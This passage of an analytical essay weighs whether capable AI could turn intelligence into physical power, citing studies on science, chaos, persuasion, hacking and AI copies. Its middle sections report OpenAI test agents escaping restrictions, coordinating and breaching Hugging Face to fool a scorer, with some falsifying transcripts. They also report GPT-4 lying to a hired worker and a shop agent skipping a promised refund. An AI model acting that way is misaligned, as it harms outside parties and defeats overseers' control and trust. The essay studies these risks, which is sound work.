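Research on protein folding supports both sides. Kelly's 2008 essay quotes, as an example of thinkism, a scenario in which an AI takes a few hours to solve the problem of how artificial proteins fold. Twelve years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many natural proteins. Working out the shape of a single protein in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and that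 earlier work allowed it to replace a great many future experiments.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often have everything they need for a discovery and still miss it. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. It also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, and suggests that great discoveries might need less data than we think. But those people must have seen Napoleon's portrait before, so they were using a lot of information that wasn't in the picture. The balloon is a better example because it needed only an idea, though nobody knows how many such ideas are left.

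*Think Twice* also lists ways to get more out of experiments: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science considerably, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much.

### A ten-year project

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and six on experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and better choices cut the time spent on experiments by a factor of *e*, the whole project speeds up by this much:

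$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{10}{4/s + 6/e}$$

| Thinking | Experiments | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| Instant | 6 years | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Instant | 3 years | 3 years | 3.33 |

Making thought ten times faster saves more than three and a half years. Making it ten times faster again saves about four months, and making it instant after that would save only another two weeks.

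Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a name for what the table measures. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits AI could bring, suggests that we should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists talk about the returns to labour or land. An air force with spare planes gains a lot from hiring another pilot, but one that has run out of planes gains almost nothing. In the same way, we can ask how much a little more intelligence would help with a task, given everything else the task needs. Amodei lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

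- The outside world moves at its own speed, as cells and animals do.
- Data may be lacking, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

The benefit of adding intelligence also depends on the kind added. Once thinking is nearly instant, more speed no longer helps, but better judgement still does, because each time it halves the number of experiments a project needs, the project goes twice as fast. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked quickly but dropped good ideas on weak evidence, so more speed alone would have helped them little.

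Amodei expects intelligence to make it possible to work around many of these limits over time. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same people often make several of these discoveries, and that many of them could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

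That is decent evidence that a lack of ideas sometimes holds back discovery. But in hindsight, discoveries that could have come sooner are easier to notice than those that had to wait for better tools, such as microscopes. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years without explaining why it should stop there. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

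One of Amodei's five limits is that an AI with good aims wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. A hostile AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it might be willing to do those things, so the rules would slow it down only if somebody enforced them.

### Peacocks and custom-made organisms

The journalist Timothy Lee accepts that machines will surpass people and that their aims will be hard to control. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 article in his newsletter Understanding AI, he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that such machines would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

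Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted from the principles of evolution that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and that developers are equally unable to foresee what training will produce. Lee agrees, but asks why redesigning living things should then be easy. He thinks organisms, wars, elections and cultures are too complex for anyone to understand or control fully. Cleverer people think of better experiments, but the results still surprise them, so progress often has to wait for experience.

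There is a tension in what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but predicting what evolution will produce over thousands of generations is much harder than changing an organism and seeing what happens. In 1978 scientists got bacteria to make human insulin, although nobody could predict everything that even one bacterium does. They needed a lot of experiments, which supports Lee's view of how fast such work can go. But they succeeded without fully understanding the bacteria, so useful control doesn't require full understanding. Lee expects AI to help people win battles and influence elections, and calls only "God-like" abilities far-fetched, but a system could do enormous damage without such abilities.

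He makes a stronger point when he says that chess gives the wrong idea of what intelligence can do. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple and known in advance. In terms of the ten-year project, chess is all thinking and no experiments, so nothing outside the computer limits how much it gains from thinking faster.

### Forecasting the weather and steering a ship

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even with excellent data, because small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits certain abilities in a way that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Their main example is the weather, which forecasters can predict fairly well for a few days. After about ten days, a simulation does worse than a guess based on the usual weather in that place.

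Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If new instruments make the initial measurements 1,000 times better, the error needs about ten doublings to get back to where it was, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That buys about 20 more days of useful forecast:

$$\text{extra days} = 2 \times \log_2(\text{improvement in measurement})$$

Forecasting another 20 days ahead requires measurements 1,000 times better again, or a million times better than at the start. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this, since errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in whole storms.

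In pinball, chaos sets in within seconds. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into one as large as a bumper. Nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't plan the thirteenth bounce.

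Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, it would be harder for a machine to control someone precisely over a long period. They argue that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but say it is partly an open question how far this affects the brain as a whole. Chaos is a convincing objection to stories like the one described in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which an AI makes a remark that causes its listener to speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in disaster.

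But hardly anyone who wants to influence people relies on such a chain. An insurer doesn't know which of its customers will crash this year, but it predicts the number of crashes well enough to make a profit. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, but add that those of more complicated systems can change unpredictably. A commenter on their article agrees that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but calls such a forecast "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

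*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short reply to arguments of this kind, objects that by the same reasoning people shouldn't be able to plan much either, since they live in the same chaotic world. Yet people have landed on the Moon. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do far better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has done so. The reply also points out that people can control some chaotic systems without predicting them. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings wildly, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

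Steering generally requires much less foresight than prediction does. Imagine a ship whose distance from its planned course doubles every two days if nobody corrects it. Without a rudder, a ship that is one kilometre off course today will be over 1,000 kilometres off in three weeks. If a navigator brings it back to within a kilometre every day, it will never be more than about 1.4 kilometres off, however long the voyage lasts.

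A good planner can also avoid what nobody can predict. Skilled pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and aim again. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article says that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things. These replies are convincing, but an AI that steered instead of predicting would have to keep watching the world and acting on it, which would give people more chances to notice it than one perfectly chosen remark would.

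### Long plans

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to strategy. They argue that extra cleverness helps most with forecasts of medium difficulty, because anyone can make the easy ones, and for events far enough ahead, the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. So they expect AI to make a superb engineer but to have a much smaller advantage, if any, as a chief executive.

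To test this intuition, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. In one, a human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers that propose steps she can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain customers. In the other, an AI runs everything, following a long-term strategy that it can't explain briefly, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of millions of possible replies and counter-replies. Barak and Edelman think such elaborate plans are of little use outside games, because customers and rivals keep doing things the plan doesn't cover. If they are right, people with good AI tools should be able to compete with an AI that plots against them.

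Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. They infer that long-range decisions depend less on the kind of ability these tests measure. But the scores also reflect who wants to be a doctor and how boards choose executives.

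Their point about training is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for success, so the system has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. In real life, nobody can go back ten years to retry a plan that failed.

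Barak and Edelman wrote their essay when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models on programming and mathematics, and METR's time horizons have grown much further than one would expect from the essay. However, a computer can check the result of a programming task but not that of a ten-year strategy.

The line between the two kinds of work is also less sharp than Barak and Edelman suggest. One commenter on their essay points out that scientists pursue very long plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, long before anyone knew whether the approach would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned the outline into a proof. Many politicians, by contrast, plan only as far as the next election.

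### Cats and emus

Cegłowski has a simpler reason to doubt that intelligence brings power, because intelligent people often can't make animals do what they want. He describes Hawking with a cat that won't get into its carrier, then imagines a strong, healthy Einstein with the same problem. Einstein would have to use force, his intelligence wouldn't help him do that, and the cat might resist quite well. Even an army failed in 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were damaging farmland. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up after killing far fewer than the farmers had hoped.

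These examples show that a clever side can fail on a particular attempt, but they are weaker evidence about what it can achieve in the end. Most cat owners do get their cats to the vet, for instance by leaving the carrier open for a few days with food inside. Australian authorities later paid a bounty for each dead emu, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Intelligence helped by letting people drop a method that didn't work and think of another.

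People could fail in these cases and try again because neither cats nor emus learn what their opponents are planning. But if a machine tried to seize power and failed, people would then know its goal and could switch it off before it tried again.

### What a small advantage is worth

Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, so they would have to show that every such strategy fails. Chaos also affects both sides of a contest. A general doesn't have to foresee the whole battle, only slightly more of it than the enemy does.

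How much such an edge is worth depends on the contest. Suppose a woman with £10 bets against a man with £90 until one of them has all the money. If each bet is equally likely to go either way, she wins everything 10% of the time. If she has a small edge and wins 52% of the bets, the result depends on the size of the stakes:

| Stake per bet | Chance that she ends up with all £100 |
|---|---|
| £1 | 55% |
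| £10 | 14% |

With small stakes, a tiny edge is enough to overcome her opponent's ninefold advantage in money, because it adds up over hundreds of bets. With large stakes, luck decides the outcome before the edge can add up. Trading shares and improving products are like a long series of small bets, so a slightly better system could gradually end up with most of the money. A coup is more like a few large bets, so an AI that attempted one would need a much bigger advantage.

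The man can also stop playing once he notices that he is losing. Lee emphasises that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He also expects people to have other AI systems advising them, which would reduce the rogue AI's advantage.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good test of whether cheap thinking produces results, because millions of programmers already use AI and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and tracked the effect from the first lines of code to the finished product.

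Tools that complete a line of code increased the number of commits, which are saved changes to a program, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, which are versions published for others to use, by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total app use.

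They attribute the gap to weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and get it ready for users, and faster coding doesn't speed up these steps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low, so more AI can't easily make up for a lack of human effort, just as more planes can't make up for a lack of pilots. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity, where AI and human effort start out equally important, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%.

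That ceiling exists because the amount of human effort stays fixed. If later systems can also do the checking and deciding, the estimate won't apply to them. Part of the limit would remain, because no improvement in AI would give customers more hours to use apps. But the number of users matters less to the danger argument than to a company, because someone who breaks into a bank's network needs working code but no customers.

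A second study shows people starting to hand over the checking. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

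The company's output per engineer reached about twice its earlier rate, but not until the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with practice. Output hardly increased in the company's oldest code. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

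Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of the code than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company had to undo or repair did not rise, which suggests that quality held up, at least over this period.

He and colleagues say that the company was unusually favourable to AI, so its gains are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and a pull request isn't the same as a useful product. Still, the study shows that people may remove a human bottleneck once they get tired of it. The engineers didn't have enough time to review code, so they let machines do more of it, much as a bank might let an AI approve loans.

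The amount of code AI writes is a particularly poor guide to how much it adds to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) reports that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but estimates that it has raised output by only 3.6%. People would probably have written much of that code themselves without AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is closer to what Kelly had in mind, because it involves physical work with living material as well as work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised the accuracy of people without expertise on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

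Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

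The contrast between the two results fits Kelly's view that knowing what to do is only part of getting it done. But the studies used different tasks and people, so the contrast is only suggestive. A trial of this size also can't distinguish no help from moderate help when almost everyone fails. Language models might have helped some of the novices get further, even if they didn't complete the whole sequence.

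The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Better models might give clearer instructions or detect a mistake sooner, but the results would still depend on how well a beginner did the physical work. The trial is therefore good evidence of how advice affected beginners in 2025, but provides very little evidence of what a far more capable system could do with experienced staff or laboratory robots.

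## How software without a body can act on the world

Unlike the novices in the laboratory, who mostly lacked skill, a very capable program might know exactly what to do, but it would have no hands. Many people therefore object that a program in a data centre can't do anything physical.

A program can only send signals out of a computer, but those signals can reach people and machines that do physical work. A manager who works from home can get a warehouse built in much the same way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the powerful AI he expects as having no body but being able to use a computer to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a system's effects depend not only on its ability but also on what people allow it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

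Software can affect the physical world in at least five ways: by persuading people, breaking into networks, moving money, hiring workers and controlling machines. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

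The strongest group of human persuaders consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI beat them |
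|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI won mostly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still lost by 4.1 points. But when the AI had to write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so an AI could make things up without becoming much less persuasive.

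The fourth experiment measured what people did rather than what they thought. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

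The fading matters less to a persuader who needs a single decision, such as a fraudster who wants a clerk to approve one payment, than to someone who needs an ally for ten years. The experiments also involved small stakes and strangers who had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI might not beat a persuader whom the audience already knows and trusts. A commander giving an order to his pilot is such a persuader.

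### Breaking into a simulated company

An attack on a computer network needs less cooperation from people, because the target is also software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out such an attack on a simulated company network. The complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

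In May a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard, finishing 3 in 10 would require getting each step right about 96.3% of the time, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98.4%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the success rate of a long attack. With only ten attempts each, though, the difference between the two versions could be luck.

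The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI says no model had solved it before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, it simulates an industrial control system, the software that runs equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

Neither result shows that a model could break into a well-defended organisation. The simulated networks were small, and nobody was defending them. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

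### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of them got round these restrictions, found one another and attacked outside systems, mainly Hugging Face's.

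OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

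The agents divided up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger computing budget. This successor assigned jobs to others. Some agents ran experiments that gave the group useful information but might have made them fail their own task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

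The agents did all this to pass a test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had found another way to produce the required answers, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

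The agents' engineering was impressive, but their judgement was terrible. Unlike the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which gave up on good ideas too early, these agents hardly ever gave up. They spent days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. They also got in one another's way, and one complained on the board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

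The attack shrank on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face detected the break-in and contained it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police and then the public, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July and discovered three days later that its own agents had broken in.

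Meanwhile, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alarm on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. It locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed some of its training runs and tightened its controls. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers.

This is strong evidence that software can leave a restricted environment and do unauthorised things elsewhere without a person directing it. It is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because OpenAI ran these with reduced safeguards and, in many cases, enormous computing power. The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained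 small passages the agents had falsified.

### Earning and spending money

A program with money can pay for many things it can't do itself. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real jobs, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

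The shop lost money. Anthropic's staff talked the agent into giving them discounts. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Newer models and better tools made the project mostly profitable by the end of the year. But that December, when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

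Simulated businesses do much better. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. It once saved money by promising a customer a refund and never paying it. A real customer might have complained to the owner. Simulated customers also don't spend an afternoon trying to trick the shop, as the reporters did.

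Even $8,000 is far too little to threaten a government. An AI might earn far more by trading shares or inventing products, but it is conjecture that one could build a fortune this way and keep control of it. People owned the money in these shops and could take it back whenever they liked.

### Hiring and directing people

The staff who filled the shelves in Anthropic's office did physical work in response to a program's requests. Millions of drivers and couriers already work this way, following instructions from an app because they are paid to.

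In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed to get past a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep programs out. With a tester's help, it hired someone on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 was weak by today's standards and couldn't have used the site without help, but the worker needed little convincing.

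Most paid jobs look harmless on their own. A courier doesn't normally ask what is in a parcel, and an electrician can wire a building without knowing what its tenant plans to do there. Larger jobs are harder to arrange anonymously, because banks and landlords check who their customers are. Somebody also has to check the work, which is difficult for an employer who can't visit.

### Controlling machines

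Software has already caused physical damage. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. People planned both attacks, but the commands that did the damage went through computers.

Such attacks are hard to carry out. Cary and Cebul's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* explains that industrial systems have unusual structures and often use private protocols, so skill at attacking office networks doesn't carry over easily. Cary and Cebul thought machine learning might help already skilled attackers fail less often. AISI's second simulation suggests that a general-purpose model can now do some of this work by itself, at least when nobody is defending the system.

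Robots are a more direct way for software to move things. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, using software built for that one job. Chatbots have been much worse at controlling robots. In 2025 Andon Labs connected several leading models to a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to fetch butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the work, compared with 95% for people. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no background in robotics to program a robot dog. The team that could use Claude finished more of the tasks, and did so faster, but people still did part of the work.

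Breaking something takes much less control over machines than keeping it running. One successful attack can black out a city, but a power station needs people to repair it year after year. So for now, AI depends on people in the way Richards and colleagues describe.

### What has happened and what remains conjecture

| Means of acting | Has happened in the world | Has happened only in tests | Conjecture |
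|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Political campaigns reportedly use AI to text voters | AI beats debaters and canvassers in typed conversations | AI wins lasting allies for a hostile plan |
| Networks | Agents break into Hugging Face | A model takes over a simulated company | AI holds on to stolen computers for years |
| Money | AI runs small shops with human help | AI makes a good profit over a simulated year | AI builds up and keeps a fortune |
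| Hiring | Apps assign work to drivers | A model deceives a worker to get a puzzle solved | AI runs a large secret workforce |
| Machines | Software drives taxis, and hackers cut off power | Chatbots steer small robots | AI runs factories or armies without people |

Every route has at least one real example, so software can affect the physical world. But everything in the last column requires an AI to keep an activity going for a long time while people try to stop it, and nothing in the other columns shows an AI doing that.

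### A villain who needs helpers

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that a scheming AI without a body would fail because it would have to rely on people. He imagines a villain too frail to do anything physical, who has to persuade, bribe or blackmail others into doing everything. He says that in stories about AI takeover, this villain's plans run smoothly while human governments blunder. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that gets in the way of a plan, and he thinks other people are its greatest source.

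His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and depended on others for information about how Ukrainians would react. Informants told spies what they wanted to hear, spies did the same for senior officers, and by the time the reports reached Putin they were badly wrong. Although he controlled an entire state, he couldn't get reliable help. A program that learned about the world only through people's messages could be misled in the same way.

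People also cheat systems that try to manage them. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trigger higher fares, and websites full of fake users clicking on fake adverts. The reporters who emptied the vending machine did much the same two years after he wrote. Elkus also points out that US health authorities, despite their enormous resources, couldn't get the public to wear masks consistently during the pandemic.

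These examples show that it is hard to make a whole population do something. But a schemer may need only a few people, and it can choose whom to ask. If 1 stranger in 100 will do a dubious favour, a schemer that asks 500 strangers has an over 99% chance of getting at least one to agree. But if 1 in 100 also reports the request to somebody who investigates, the schemer is just as likely to be caught. And if a plan requires twenty particular people, each with a 90% chance of doing what they promised, it will work only about 12% of the time.

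Friction is therefore a serious problem for long plans that depend on particular people, but a much smaller one for a quick crime in which any helper will do. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover stories. Hackers and fraudsters steal large sums over the internet without meeting anyone. The attack on Hugging Face needed no human helpers, so his argument hardly applies to it.

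### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers a large population of AI copies rather than a single hostile system. He assumes that no copy is cleverer than a skilled person working from home, and asks us to imagine a huge number of such people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. If that would worry us, he argues, the same number of AI systems in data centres should too.

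To estimate the number, he compares the computing needed to train a model with the computing needed to run it, using figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Training the first model as capable as a person would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the same amount of computing could buy:

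$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The computing power used to train the model could also run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and over a thousand times Google's staff. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

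The answer depends heavily on two guesses. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be three million copies instead of Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei expects companies to have enough computers for millions of copies by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Three million copies working at a hundred times human speed could do as much thinking as Karnofsky's 300 million, though both groups would have to wait for the same experiments, deliveries and replies from people.

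Thousands of copies would solve some of the villain's problems. They could check one another's information, and if one helper failed, some could already be looking for a replacement. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so a million of them may be no better than one at noticing that a plan is bad. For example, hundreds of agents on the message board tried to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

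Secrecy also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If only one copy in a million gave the plan away, a population of 300 million would include 300 that did. Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which a population can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly.

Karnofsky thinks that switching off the servers, the obvious human response, would make things harder for the copies but wouldn't stop them. They might persuade or pay people to rent property and computers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. He calls these scenarios speculative, and those that involve human allies are subject to the friction Elkus describes.

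The Hugging Face attack makes it more believable that AIs could hide, since OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. But those agents were running on OpenAI's computers and could do nothing more once their runs ended. To escape that dependence, a population of copies would need computers and electricity that people couldn't easily cut off. The copies would also have to cooperate against the people running them, and we can't tell whether they would from an estimate of their number.

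## What must be added before capable software becomes a threat

Whether a million copies would work together against people depends on how people set them up and what goals the copies pursue, and neither follows from their intelligence. Even if both premises are true, the argument for danger also assumes that the software can act, that it or its users have harmful aims, and that opposition fails. People dispute all three assumptions.

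### Answering and acting

A model might be able to solve any problem in chemistry but run on a computer with no network connection and stop after each answer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in their October 2026 paper that such superhuman performance doesn't by itself show that a system is dangerous. They distinguish cognitive capability, what a system can demonstrably do on particular tasks, from agency, how a system in use chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task.

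A model gets most of its agency from the software around it. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model in a loop where the model proposes a step, a control program carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. Stored notes let the agent continue a task from one day to the next, and the passwords it is given determine what it can affect.

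If a company asks a model about an unpaid invoice in a chat window, the model drafts a reminder and somebody decides whether to send it. The same model running in a loop with access to the company's email and bank account could send the reminder, see a week later that no money had arrived, and hire a debt collector. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, not of the model. They add that an agent's freedom is separate from its reliability, since a company can give an unreliable agent wide permissions or keep a reliable one under close supervision.

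People can therefore limit agency. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete the records itself, however clever it is, though it might persuade an employee to delete them. But people also have good reason to supply agency, because an agent that chases an unpaid invoice saves more work than one that only drafts a letter.

Grace doubts that useful agents have to be the dangerous kind. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which keeps a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do it. The other extreme is a thermostat that would build a mining empire to keep one room at the right temperature. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw, and buyers of AI may feel the same. That is a good reason to expect few machines like the thermostat. But the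 research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could repair broken software they had not been prepared for, so useful agents have already gone well beyond fixed reflexes.

Some harm requires no agency. If a hospital follows a model's mistaken advice about doses, patients may die even though the model only answered a question.

### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

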